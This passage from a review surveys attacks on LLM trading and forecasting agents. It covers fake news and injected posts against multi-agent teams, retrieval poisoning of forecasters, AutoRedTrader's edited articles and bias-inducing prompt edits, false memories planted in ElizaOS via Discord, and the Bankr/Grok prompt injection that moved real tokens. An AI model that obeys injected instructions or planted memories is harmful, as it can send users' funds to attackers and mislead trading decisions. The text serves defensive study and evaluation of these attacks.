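The override worked almost every time because it combined a command with control of the risk manager's decision, which no later step could reverse. Na and colleagues therefore don't conclude that risk managers are easier to fool than analysts. They suggest that an intact risk manager may have blocked many of the hijacked trader's proposals, although they did not test this by removing the risk manager.

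The workshop paper *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* describes the same five attacks on the same four roles, using six technology stocks. It appears to be an earlier version of this study, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Which direction the system already leaned

The false articles seem slightly better at triggering sales than purchases. Na and colleagues attribute this to the system's tendency to buy. It already bought on 40% of days, so there were stronger reasons not to buy on the remaining days.

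A simpler explanation is that Tesla lowered the overall purchase rate. The clean system never bought Tesla, so all 61 Tesla days counted as opportunities to trigger a purchase, a third of the total for the five assets. False articles triggered purchases on only three of those days. Without Tesla, they triggered purchases on 26% of eligible days and sales on 19%, so the purchase rate becomes the higher of the two. The same reversal occurs for injected posts, with rates of 36% for purchases and 26% for sales.

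For most assets, but not Apple, false articles worked better when they pushed the system in the direction it already leaned. On Microsoft, which the clean system usually bought, false good news succeeded on 12 of 22 eligible days and false bad news on 6 of 58. On Tesla, false bad news succeeded on 9 of 16 days.

When Na and colleagues raised the share of falsified articles from 10% to 40%, the success rate for purchases rose from 19.1% to 28.4%, but raising the share to 80% increased the rate only to 30.6%. For injected posts, the rate fell from 24.0% to 19.1% and then rose to 26.8%.

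Small differences between these rates may be due to chance. Na and colleagues repeated each GPT-4.1 test three times on 50 asset-days (one asset on one day each), and the success rates of attacks on individual roles typically varied by about seven percentage points. They repeated only the runs with attacks.

### What a vote can stop

Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts, covering prices, news and social media, to compare ways of combining their reports. They tested a vote, a chain, a central aggregator, and a design in which the analysts revise their reports after reading one another's. The next table gives the success rates with GPT-4.1.

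| Design | False articles, sell | False articles, buy | Injected posts, sell | Injected posts, buy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 1.6% | 51.2% |
| Peer revision | 1.7% | 14.2% | 4.1% | 28.1% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 10.5% | 44.8% |
| Central aggregator | 5.6% | 23.6% | 21.0% | 33.2% |

The majority vote resisted false bad news almost perfectly but was the worst design against false good news. On 44.6% of eligible days, at least one of the other two analysts already wanted to buy, so misleading the news analyst was enough to complete a majority. The success rate of false good news was almost the same, at 44.2%. If both figures cover the same days, the false articles changed the news analyst's vote almost every time it mattered, although nine in ten of the articles it read were genuine.

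False bad news failed because almost no other analyst voted to sell. Without an attack, the vote produced 293 holds, 11 purchases and one sale. In a falling market, more analysts would probably vote to sell, and the vote might then be just as vulnerable to false bad news.

When the attacker gave altered text to two of the three analysts, the attack's success rate for purchases rose to 68.7%. It stayed below 100% because the text didn't always persuade both analysts. Na and colleagues compare this with Byzantine fault tolerance, the study of how many faulty members a group can have and still reach a sound decision. A vote protects the system as long as the misled analysts are a minority and the honest ones agree.

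Na and colleagues summarise the designs with a score for how much of a false signal should survive:

APS = (1 − p) / (1 + k)

Here *p* is 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise, and *k* counts the extra stages that combine or revise the reports. The central aggregator scores 1, the chain 1/2, peer revision 1/3 and the vote 0. The researchers devised the score after seeing the results. It correlates well with the four designs' average success rates (0.85 for GPT-4.1), but only weakly with the individual results across both models (0.18).

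The score is based on the assumption that each extra stage dilutes a false claim. With Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, false bad news succeeded on 29.0% of eligible days under peer revision and on 16.7% with the central aggregator. The analysts may have repeated the false claim when they revised their reports, which would have strengthened it.

Dividing the work did help overall. A single GPT-4.1 agent switched to buying on 70.2% of eligible days, compared with 29.1% to 48.1% for the four team designs. These figures also include an attack that needs access to an agent's prompt. With Qwen3, the rates were 87.9% for the single agent and 60.1% to 82.2% for the teams.

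### Changed decisions and lost money

A changed decision often had no effect on the account. Na and colleagues replaced one day's decision at a time in a backtest that started with $100,000. The fake override changed 97.2% of decisions, but the typical successful attempt made no difference to the final balance, and the average attempt lowered it by $43. The biased researcher changed only 47.6% of decisions but lowered the final balance by an average of $60 per attempt. The hijacked trader raised the final balance by an average of $40, although its typical successful attempt lowered it by $85.

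The account's rules explain many of the zeros. The account was always either fully invested in one asset or entirely in cash, so a buy order did nothing if it already held the asset, and a sell order did nothing if it didn't. The averages also combine attacks aimed at purchases with attacks aimed at sales. A gain from one can cancel a loss from the other, so an average near zero doesn't mean every attack was harmless.

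A second backtest repeated the false good news throughout the period. The returns below are in percentage points relative to buying and holding the asset.

| Design | Success rate | Clean | With false articles | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | 44.2% | +12.27 | +0.27 | −12.01 |
| Chain | 41.6% | +4.62 | −0.40 | −5.02 |
| Central aggregator | 23.6% | +5.37 | +1.37 | −4.00 |
| Peer revision | 14.2% | +6.31 | +3.10 | −3.20 |

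The vote had the best return without an attack and lost the most under attack. It rarely led to a purchase, so its advantage probably came from staying in cash while the assets fell. One successful false article was enough to put all the money into the asset, and the analysts almost never agreed to sell afterwards. The account then performed much like one that bought and held the asset, which would explain why the vote's advantage shrank to almost nothing.

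In this table, the designs against which attacks succeeded more often also lost more. Injected posts, however, succeeded least often against peer revision (28.1%) but caused it the second-largest loss (6.46 points). Success rates are therefore an unreliable guide to losses, though the two can still rise and fall together when the attack and the account rules stay the same.

### How hostile posts change a forecast

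A false signal can affect a team without changing its order. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured this with the belief-shift score, the average difference between the forecasts with and without an attack:

BSS = (1 / TN) Σ (f_attack − f_clean)

The sum runs over *T* decision times and *N* assets. If the social-media analyst's forecast for Norvale falls from 0.5 to −0.3, the shift for that decision is −0.8. A negative average means the attack made the forecasts more pessimistic. The paper gives no unit for the forecasts, so the score is mainly useful for comparing agents within the experiment.

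The basic team has analysts for social media, news and company fundamentals, a coordinator that combines their reports, and a risk controller. One attacker wrote only negative posts about Apple, and another wrote positive or negative posts at random. Sua and colleagues set the attacker's share of the posts read by the social media analyst at levels from 15% to 75%. They did not test how hard it would be to get the posts into the feed.

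The next table shows the effect of the negative posts on the final forecast and on the cumulative return, in percentage points.

| Design | Forecast shift, 15% hostile | Forecast shift, 75% hostile | Return change, 15% hostile | Return change, 75% hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | −1.15 | −1.39 | −5.2 | −5.4 |
| One coordinator | −0.41 | −0.59 | −0.6 | −4.4 |
| Two coordinators | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
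| Separate bull and bear coordinators | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Three overlapping coordinators | −0.31 | −0.40 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| TradingAgents | −0.25 | −0.15 | −2.1 | −1.7 |

The single agent did worst at both levels. With one coordinator, the final forecast moved about half as far as the social-media analyst's, because the other two analysts still had clean material. But the coordinator didn't always reduce the effect. At the highest level, the random posts made the social-media analyst more optimistic by 0.28 and the coordinator more optimistic by 0.36.

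As in Na and colleagues' experiment, a small amount of hostile content caused much of the damage to the team's judgement. When 15% of posts were hostile, the coordinator's judgement shifted more than two thirds as far as it did at 75%. The return fell more abruptly, by 0.6 points at 15% and 3.2 points at 30%.

With separate bull and bear coordinators, the final forecast shifted about as much as with one coordinator, but the loss at 75% was less than a third as large. Forecast shifts, like changed decisions, are therefore an incomplete guide to losses.

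The three overlapping coordinators gave the best returns, perhaps simply because one of them stayed nearly unaffected by the attack, rather than for the reason that Sua and colleagues give. Each coordinator concentrates on two of the three analysts. At the highest level, the two that relied on the social-media analyst shifted by −0.62 and −0.76, while the one that relied on news and fundamentals shifted by only −0.03. A final agent then combines the three views, with instructions to favour agreement and give outliers less weight. Here the outlier was the nearly unaffected coordinator, so applying the rule strictly would have favoured the misled pair. However, the final shift was −0.40, close to the plain average of the three, −0.47.

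### One stock in one month

These results cover Apple shares from 1 November to 1 December 2021, using GPT-4o-mini with five runs per condition. Sua and colleagues argue that adding more stocks or months would mainly reduce statistical uncertainty. They acknowledge that a negative campaign could have a different effect during a long market decline, when pessimism might be right.

In a repeat of the main tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the single agent again did worst. The comparison therefore depends less on GPT-4o-mini, but the repeat used the same stock and month.

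The paper emphasises a fall of about six in the annualised Sharpe ratio with one coordinator. A month is too short to measure this ratio well. For 22 trading days, a common approximation puts the standard error of a single ratio at √(252/22), or about 3.4, and five runs on the same month can't remove that uncertainty. In the TradingAgents test with 15% hostile posts, the ratio rose by 7.8 even though the return fell by 2.1 percentage points, because the account's value fluctuated less. Sua and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of lower risk rather than evidence that the attack was profitable.

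### A summary or a debate

Wang and Saxena tested three teams against the fabricated news that had misled their single agent. In the first, a chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader. In the second, three analysts report to a central aggregator, which sends the trader a combined assessment. In the third, three analysts debate over two rounds, and the trader reads the full record.

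Each design received one text of each kind for eight stocks, with five runs per text. The figures are the percentages of runs in which the action changed.

| False text | Single agent | Chain | Central aggregator | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False event | 100 | 12 | 12 | 100 |
| Market mood | 38 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Selective evidence | 62 | 47 | 20 | 88 |
| Fake indicator panel | 88 | 28 | 3 | 78 |
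| False agreement | 88 | 53 | 10 | 88 |
| **Mean** | **75** | **28** | **9** | **74** |
| **Mean against own clean decisions** | **75** | **31** | **9.5** | **83.5** |

The first row of means compares every design with the single agent's clean decisions, so it can hide an attack's effect. For example, if the single agent would hold Norvale on clean input and a false report changes the debate team's decision from buy to hold, this comparison counts no change. When scored against its own clean decisions, the debate team failed more often than the single agent. The difference may be due to chance, because the mean covers only eight stocks and each contributes 12.5 percentage points.

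In all three teams, the false claim's key words appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, so the teams differed mainly in whether the trader acted on the claim. Wang and Saxena say the aggregator gave the trader a cautious assessment, while the debate created an apparent consensus.

This is plausible, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A summary may also leave out the named source and urgent wording that made some of the false reports effective, while a full debate record can repeat them several times. Giving the trader a short summary of the same debate would help tell these explanations apart. In another test, Wang and Saxena added a false claim that analysts had agreed to sell. The attack's success rate rose from 83% to 100% for the single agent and from 97% to 100% for debate, so a claimed consensus can be persuasive even without a real discussion.

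The central aggregator's 9.5% also needs to be compared with its response to genuine news. On clean input, it made the same decisions as the single agent for all eight stocks, so it doesn't seem much more passive on an ordinary day, though only one of those decisions was a trade. Wang and Saxena did not test whether it would act on a true report of an arrest or a takeover. If it treated those reports with the same caution, some of its apparent resistance would be a reluctance to trade on any surprising news.

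Na and colleagues found that the central aggregator was the weakest of their designs against false bad news, which seems to contradict this result. But their aggregator makes the decision itself, while Wang and Saxena's writes an assessment for a separate trader that follows price trends. Under Na and colleagues' formula, this extra stage would give Wang and Saxena's design the same score as a chain. The two studies also use different models, attacks and definitions of success, so knowing that a design has a "central aggregator" isn't enough to tell whether it is safe.

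### Do three analysts count as three witnesses?

Three analysts are useful as witnesses only if the same false item is unlikely to mislead them all. Suppose each has a probability *q* of being misled and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two are wrong is:

3q²(1 − q) + q³

If three analysts judge independently and each has a 20% chance (*q*) of being misled, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three read the same false post and always react alike, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single analyst. Adding independent analysts increases the error rate if each is misled more than half the time. When *q* is 80%, for example, the majority of three is wrong 89.6% of the time.

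Wang and Saxena's analysts read one feed from three viewpoints, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Something else must have protected the central aggregator, perhaps the cautious summary or the real indicators. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* shows the extreme case in a simulated market. Every agent received eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of an asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. The agents' errors were fully correlated, and adding agents did not reduce the overall error.

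Na and colleagues' analysts are more plausibly independent because each reads a different kind of source, and in the main comparison of designs only one analyst is misled at a time. In Sua and colleagues' team, the hostile posts likewise reach only the social-media analyst. Both teams therefore have some clean evidence to weigh against the false signal. An attacker who posts the same story on a news site and on Reddit could remove much of that advantage, so checking a signal across sources has to include checking that the sources are independent.

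An attack on one kind of data can also affect another. After the false AP tweet in 2013, an analyst agent that read only prices would have seen the market fall within minutes. It could have recommended selling, and an aggregator might have taken its report as confirmation of the tweet.

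## False records planted in an agent's news archive or memory

The false AP tweet stopped moving prices within minutes, but a copy stored in an agent's archive or memory could mislead for much longer.

### The search has to find the document, and the model has to follow it

Retrieval-data poisoning works only if the agent's search returns the false document and the document then changes the model's decision. Many experiments skip the first condition by putting the false text straight into the model's input. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured both. They tested forecasting systems, which answer questions such as what a stock will return over the next five days. These systems don't place orders, but they search for news and weigh it much as a trading agent does.

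In Zhang and Stadie's study, the attacker knows the question but not which model or search method the system uses, and writes one invented news article about the question. Zhang and Stadie counted how often a forecast that had opposed the attacker's intended direction switched to it.

When the article came first among the five passages the model read, it reversed 75% to 97% of opposing stock forecasts, depending on the model. The five models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. A genuine article in the same position changed 22% of decisions and an invented one changed 64%, so the effect came mostly from the false claim rather than from reading something new.

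The article was much less effective when the system had to find it. Four of the five search methods returned it in only 2% to 4% of runs. The fifth, a hybrid that matches both words and meaning and then re-ranks the results, returned it in 14.8%.

The overall chance that a forecast reverses combines these figures:

P(reversal) = r·f + (1 − r)·b

- *r* is the chance that the search returns the false document.
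- *f* is the chance that the forecast reverses if it does.
- *b* is the chance that the forecast reverses anyway, because the model's answers vary between runs.

For the hybrid search, *r* was 0.148, *f* was 0.76 and *b* was 0.20. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 forecasts that opposed the attacker, assuming that the search finds the article equally often for all of them.

| Search result | Forecasts | Reversed |
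| --- | --- | --- |
| Includes the false article | 148 | 112 |
| Doesn't include it | 852 | 170 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **282** |

About 200 forecasts would have reversed without the article, so the attack accounts for roughly 83 reversals, or one in twelve forecasts. The model seldom read the article, but when it did, it followed it three times out of four.

### Why one document can act more than once

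The one-in-twelve chance is for a single forecast, but the false report about Norvale's licence stays in the archive afterwards. Suppose the agent makes 20 decisions while the report is there, each with the same 8.3% chance of changing because of it. On average, the report changes 1.7 of them. If the searches are independent, the chance that it changes at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.083)²⁰, or about 82%.

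In practice, an agent that repeats a query on a barely changed archive will get nearly the same documents each time, so the false report may turn up every day or never. The average is still 1.7 decisions, but it now reflects a small chance of a long run of errors and a large chance of none.

A document has more chances of being found when an agent searches with varied questions. Zhang and Stadie found that four false articles written from the same angle were no easier to find than one (25% in both cases). When the four articles covered the same event from different angles (earnings, competitors, the share price and the wider economy), the rate rose to 59%, because different searches found different articles.

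This also makes thorough research riskier. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. The other system, from xAI, averages eight runs of its Grok model. The table compares the simple product *r·f* with the measured reversal rate. All figures are percentages.

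| System and topic | Article found | Reversed when every agent or run saw it | Product | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIA, politics | 98 | 63 | 62 | 63 |
| Grok, politics | 97 | 77 | 75 | 74 |
| AIA, stocks | 88 | 54 | 48 | 33 |
| Grok, stocks | 90 | 93 | 84 | 41 |

The product predicts the political results almost exactly but is far too high for stocks, probably because "found" means that at least one agent or run found the article. If only two of eight Grok runs read it, the other six can outweigh them in the average. So on stocks, searching more multiplied exposure by five, but the final forecast was not much less reliable than the hybrid system's, which also reversed 33% of the time, mostly by chance.

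The rebuilt systems searched an archive of fewer than 5,000 passages instead of the open web. A false article would compete with much more text on the web, so a 90% retrieval rate there would be surprising.

### AutoRedTrader's edited news

In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked a trading agent that searched a pool of news and its own memory before deciding each day whether to buy, sell or hold Bitcoin. Their attack uses a language model to change one aspect of a real article, such as the cause of an event, the direction of a price movement, the tone, a financial figure or the company involved.

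One filter then checks that the edited article is still similar to the original, and another estimates how easily a detector would flag it. If the article fails, a model rewrites it in an academic or journalistic style. Liu and colleagues say that only articles passing both filters enter the pool, but in their printed algorithm a rewritten article has to pass only the detection test, so it could differ greatly from the original and still enter the pool.

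The edits change little of the wording, but some change the meaning substantially. One type reverses every positive or negative implication in the article, and the instructions for altering figures specify changing dollar amounts by roughly 50% or more.

The attack also learns from the agent's past decisions. After each round, the software compares what the agent did with what it would have done on clean news, and counts which types of edit changed the decision. The weight of each type in the next round is:

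w = 1 + α·h

Here *h* is the number of past successes and *α* sets how strongly they count. If *α* is 1, a type that has worked three times has a weight of 4, so the software picks it four times as often as one that has never worked.

Liu and colleagues ran the attack on 60 days of Bitcoin data from March and April 2023, adding edited articles every day. They compared it with three general methods that they adapted to financial news. LIFE generates fake news, Pliny is a collection of prompts for getting around a model's safeguards, and AutoRedTeamer searches for attacks automatically. They also tested their attack with its components removed one at a time. The days column is the success rate multiplied by 60, and the other figures are percentages.

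| Attack | Exposure rate | Success rate | Days changed | Cumulative return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | | | 23.50 |
| LIFE | 73.00 | 15.00 | 9 | 39.86 |
| Pliny | 35.00 | 16.67 | 10 | 52.73 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 43.67 | 21.67 | 13 | 44.18 |
| **AutoRedTrader** | **69.00** | **26.67** | **16** | **22.27** |
| Without filters | 63.00 | 18.33 | 11 | 34.61 |
| Without feedback | 64.00 | 21.67 | 13 | 40.13 |
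| Without changes to the agent's context | 63.33 | 23.33 | 14 | 39.36 |
| Without small edits | 58.33 | 21.67 | 13 | 38.21 |
| Without rewriting | 66.00 | 18.33 | 11 | 21.64 |

The exposure rate is the share of retrieved items that are false, which is different from *r* in the formula above. All the exposure rates are consistent with a total of 300 retrieved items, or five a day. The attack changed only 16 decisions, although an agent retrieving five items a day would have read an average of 3.5 false ones, and at least one on nearly every day.

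This reverses the pattern for stock forecasts, where the system rarely found the article but usually followed it. AutoRedTrader can create an altered copy of every article in the pool, so the search unsurprisingly returns many of the copies. But the genuine versions remain in the pool too, and the agent may well read both. LIFE had the highest exposure and the lowest success rate, so a false article that is easy to retrieve isn't necessarily persuasive.

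Liu and colleagues conclude that every component contributes to the attack. But the differences are small, two to five days out of 60, and they don't report repeated runs or how many decisions would change between two runs on clean news. In Zhang and Stadie's study, 17% of opposing stock forecasts reversed on a clean rerun. If the agent Liu and colleagues tested varied half as much, chance alone could account for five of the 16 days.

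The agent's memory makes the daily count harder to interpret. The memory stores retrieved news and the agent's own previous outputs, so after the first changed decision, the attacked agent and the clean one have different histories. If their decisions differ on day 40, the cause might be that day's news or something the agent stored on day 10.

The financial effect is also weak. AutoRedTrader lowered the return by 1.23 percentage points, while the other three attacks, which were also meant to mislead, raised it by 16 to 29 points. Liu and colleagues treat the small loss as supporting evidence of harm, but it could easily be luck, given how much the other attacks raised the return.

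### What an outsider could not do

One component of AutoRedTrader changes the agent's standing instructions rather than the news. It adds text that pushes the agent towards a known human bias, such as overconfidence, fear of losses or following the crowd. Someone who can only publish articles couldn't do this. Without this component, the attack changed 14 decisions instead of 16.

The feedback component also needs inside access, because the attacker has to see the agent's decisions and run a second copy of the agent to know what it would have decided on clean news. Removing the feedback reduced the total to 13. Liu and colleagues never removed both components together, so neither 26.67% nor 23.33% applies to an attacker who can only publish.

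### False articles in a crawled news archive

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested an attacker with only that ability on a much larger archive of 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl News, a public collection gathered automatically from news sites. The three target forecasters, built on small open models, estimated the probability of "yes" for 500 questions whose outcomes were already known. Each forecaster wrote several search queries, retrieved up to 20 articles, rated their relevance, summarised the best ones, and took the median of five forecasts.

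For each question, a small language model wrote articles of 350 to 500 words supporting the answer the attacker wanted. Lu and Zhang added these to their own copy of the archive rather than publishing them. A real attacker would also have to get a crawler to collect the articles in time.

The next table shows how often the articles moved a forecast from below 50% to above it, using the forecaster with ordinary instructions.

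| False articles per question | Forecasts changed to "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

The false claims did not cause all of these changes. About 12% of forecasts crossed the halfway mark when Lu and Zhang ran the system again, and 30% moved to "yes" after they added five articles meant to be neutral. Subtracting the 30% leaves 44 percentage points for five false articles. They did not test a single neutral article, but its effect presumably lies between 12% and 30%, which would leave 26 to 44 points for one false article.

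The neutral articles may not have been very neutral. One question asked whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent, and the printed neutral article alleges subpoenas and a shortfall in its reserves. The attack article reports that Tether has filed for bankruptcy, which practically answers the question. After five such articles, the model's forecast rose from 15% to 95%. That rise is a reasonable response to a bankruptcy filing, so the model's error was believing the report.

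Lu and Zhang's search returned 84% of the false articles, while a comparable search in Zhang and Stadie's study returned 2%. Lu and Zhang's forecasters used several queries and looked at up to 20 articles instead of five passages. The relevance check then made the problem worse by giving false articles an average score of 5.8 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones, because text written for a question is very relevant to it.

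A forecaster with a stricter relevance threshold and more cautious instructions was more accurate on clean news but slightly easier to mislead. The stricter threshold removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the false ones, so on average 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of ten for the ordinary version.

These forecasters are weak even without an attack. Lu and Zhang evaluate them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. Only 15% of the questions resolved as "yes", so always answering 15% would score 0.127. The best forecaster with access to news did worse, at 0.184. Model size can't be the only reason it was susceptible to false articles, however, since Zhang and Stadie's newer models also followed most of the ones they read.

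Some of the false articles improved the forecasts. The ordinary forecaster was biased toward "yes", so false articles supporting "no" lowered its Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217. Zhang and Stadie likewise found that average accuracy barely changed under attack, because the forecasts became better when the attacker guessed right and worse otherwise. An operator who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss either attack.

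### Does the publisher's name matter?

Lu and Zhang labelled the same articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the most common publishers in the archive. The average forecast rose by 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 respectively, so the label made almost no difference. Wang and Saxena contrast this with their own wording test, in which a false report stopped working once they removed its source. They conclude that signs of attribution affect a trading agent but not a forecaster.

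The two experiments changed different things, so they don't support that conclusion very well. Lu and Zhang changed only the publisher label attached to the article. In every version, the text imitated news-agency reporting and quoted named officials and analysts. Their system also reduces each article to bullet points before it makes a forecast, and the summary instructions don't require the publisher's name, so the label may never have reached the forecasting step.

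Wang and Saxena removed words from the report itself, which their agent read directly. Both findings could be true of the same model, since it would respond to a source named in the sentence it is reading but ignore a label that it hardly sees.

A list of allowed publishers can still help if the software enforces it outside the model. When Lu and Zhang kept only articles from the 2,000 most common publishers, false articles from obscure sites had no measurable effect. But the attack regained its full effect when the same articles carried the name of a listed publisher. The list therefore protects an archive only if the operator can verify where each article came from.

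Another defence is to make a separate forecast from each article and take the median. This reduced the effect of one false article to about the level of chance, but five false articles still changed 52% of forecasts because they often outnumbered the genuine ones.

### False memories in ElizaOS

An agent normally writes its own notes, so an attack on its memory has the extra step of getting the agent to write the false record. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies email attacks on personal assistants. These attacks succeed only if the agent stores the false record without the user noticing, and the record survives into later sessions and changes what the agent does.

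Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, carried out such an attack on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The attacker sends the agent a message on Discord, a chat platform. Most of the message imitates the format of the agent's stored conversations and contains an invented exchange in which transfers go to the attacker's address. The message ends with a harmless question about flowers.

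The agent answers the question about flowers, and the software stores the whole message. Later, a different user on X asks the agent to send cryptocurrency. The software retrieves the stored conversation, and the agent sends the money to the attacker. The attack is both memory poisoning and prompt injection.

The record lasted because ElizaOS keeps its history outside the model, in a database that survives a restart. Agents built with it also share one history across users, sessions and platforms, so a stranger on Discord could affect a customer on X. An agent that kept each user's history separate would have limited the damage to the attacker's own conversations.

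Patlan and colleagues also wrote a false instruction directly into the database of an agent that handles transfers on the Cosmos blockchain network, and that agent also sent the money to the wrong address. This attack requires access to the database, much as TradeTrap's edits require access to saved trading records. Both memory attacks used test networks, where the tokens have no value. The study's one transfer of real cryptocurrency came from an ordinary prompt injection on X.

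### Which defences worked

Patlan and colleagues first tried marking posts from X as untrusted data and telling the model not to obey instructions in them. This stopped ordinary prompt injection but not the attack through memory. A stored record appears to be part of the agent's own past, so a transfer to the attacker looks consistent with what the agent has done before. The defence also failed without a planted memory if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer.

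To test this more widely, they built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks. Its trading section has 78 tasks and up to 390 attacks per condition. They compared three versions of the agent's instructions: a basic version, one with security warnings, and one that required the user's confirmation before a transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The figures are percentages.

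| Model | Prompt injection, security warnings | False memory, basic | False memory, security warnings | False memory, confirmation | Tasks completed without attack, basic | Tasks completed without attack, confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12 | 79 | 64 | 45 | 68 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0 | 74 | 57 | 36 | 95 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 96 | 74 | 44 | 87 | 14 |
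| GPT-4o-mini | 55 | 95 | 94 | 54 | 87 | 3 |

When given security warnings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted almost every prompt injection but followed 57% of the false memories. All four models tested are old, so current ones may do better. The benchmark inserts the false memory into the model's input every time, so it measures how often a model follows a planted record, not how often an attacker could plant one or the agent would retrieve it.

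Requiring confirmation appears to be the best of these defences, but it nearly disabled three of the agents. Even without an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed only two of the 78 tasks, presumably because it kept asking for confirmation and no user was there to give it. Attacks may have succeeded less often partly because the agents did so little. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 still completed most of its tasks, and more than a third of the attacks on it succeeded.

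Fine-tuning the model worked much better. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added false memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. Successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to two (1.7%), and the model completed slightly more tasks than before when it was not under attack. However, these were single-step tasks, and the test did not include an attacker who adapted to the fine-tuned model.

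It is also unclear whether this training would protect an agent from false facts. A model can learn that a memory shouldn't redirect a payment, because the user has already named the recipient. But the model can't use the user's request in the same way to detect a false note that Norvale has lost its licence.

Patlan and colleagues also suggest integrity checks on stored records, a fixed list of approved addresses, and confirmation through a separate channel such as email. An address list would have blocked the transfers to the attacker regardless of the model's input, but it would not prevent a bad trade in an approved stock.

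### Access, duration and deletion

A one-off false headline needs less access than most of these attacks, but it also ends sooner.

| Attack | Access needed | How long it can act | What the operator has to delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-off false headline | A public account, if the feed carries the post | Until the post leaves the feed | Nothing, unless the agent stored it |
| AutoRedTrader | The news pool, the agent's decisions and its instructions | As long as the articles, or memories based on them, remain | The edited articles, the memories and the added instructions |
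| False articles for forecasters | A website that the crawler covers | As long as searches include the article's date | The articles and any copies |
| ElizaOS, through Discord | Permission to message the agent | Until somebody removes the record | The message and later records based on it |
| ElizaOS, through the database | Write access to the database | Until somebody removes the record | The same records, after closing the access |

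The ElizaOS attack through Discord needs about as little access as a false post, but it doesn't end on its own, whereas false articles in an archive can expire even if nobody notices them. Lu and Zhang's forecasters searched only the previous 60 days, so they would have stopped retrieving a planted article after that. A shorter search window would limit the damage further, but it would also exclude the older background an archive is meant to provide.

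ElizaOS also stores successful transactions and retrieves them as examples for later ones, so each transfer to the attacker could add another record containing his address. An operator could find these records by searching the database for the address, but a false claim about Norvale would be harder to find this way because the agent may have reworded it in each note.

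## Attacks on agents that held real money

The ElizaOS researchers mostly stole worthless test tokens from agents they had set up themselves. In May 2026, attackers took tokens with real market value from users of Bankr, a service whose bot trades and transfers cryptocurrency for people who send it ordinary messages, including public posts on X. Bankr had two incidents that month, 15 days apart, and some reports appear to have mixed them up.

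### Grok's wallet

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, Bankrbot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these accounts belongs to xAI's chatbot, Grok, whose public replies to people on X were enough to operate its wallet. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI managed the wallet, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

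On 4 May, an attacker got Grok to turn a disguised message into a plain transfer request to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated this as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token, to the attacker. The wallet also held a Bankr membership token, which reportedly gave it wider permission to make transfers.

There is little doubt that the transfer happened, because it is on a public blockchain and Bankrbot reported it the same day, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Bankr's team also confirmed that a prompt injection had caused Grok to issue the instruction. Other details are less certain. The attacker's message had disappeared by the time CryptoSlate looked for it, so CryptoSlate relied on other people's posts for the wording. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker gave the wallet its membership token, while CryptoSlate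 reports that the wallet already held it. Estimates of the transferred tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000.

Two public databases list the case, but they add little independent confirmation. The summary in the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) is machine-written, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies most of the steps with "reportedly".

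The attack was evasion because it changed Grok's input without changing either model. Only Grok followed instructions from an untrusted source. Bankrbot received a clear request from the account that owned the wallet, the kind of request its developers built it to carry out. A filter that checked Bankrbot's input for suspicious wording might well have found nothing wrong.

To prevent this kind of chain, an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored Grok's replies. The founder said the developers left that block out when they rewrote the software and have since added a stronger one. Bankr also offers a switch that stops replies on X from triggering actions, and limits on who can use an account's API keys (the credentials that let other software connect). The switch would have stopped this attack, but the key limits probably wouldn't have, because the order arrived as a public reply.

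Bankr said 80% of the funds had been returned. But a group of DRB holders said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details.

### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. It said it had temporarily locked its systems and would reimburse all losses. The announcement, which The Merkle reproduces, does not state how much was lost or how the attacker gained access.

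| | 4 May | 19 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallets | Grok's | 14 |
| Reported loss | $150,000 to $200,000 | $170,000 or $440,000 |
| Explanation | Prompt injection through Grok | The same, but unconfirmed |
| Source of the explanation | Bankr's team | A reply from Bankrbot's account |
| Repayment | About 80% returned | Bankr promised to repay everything |

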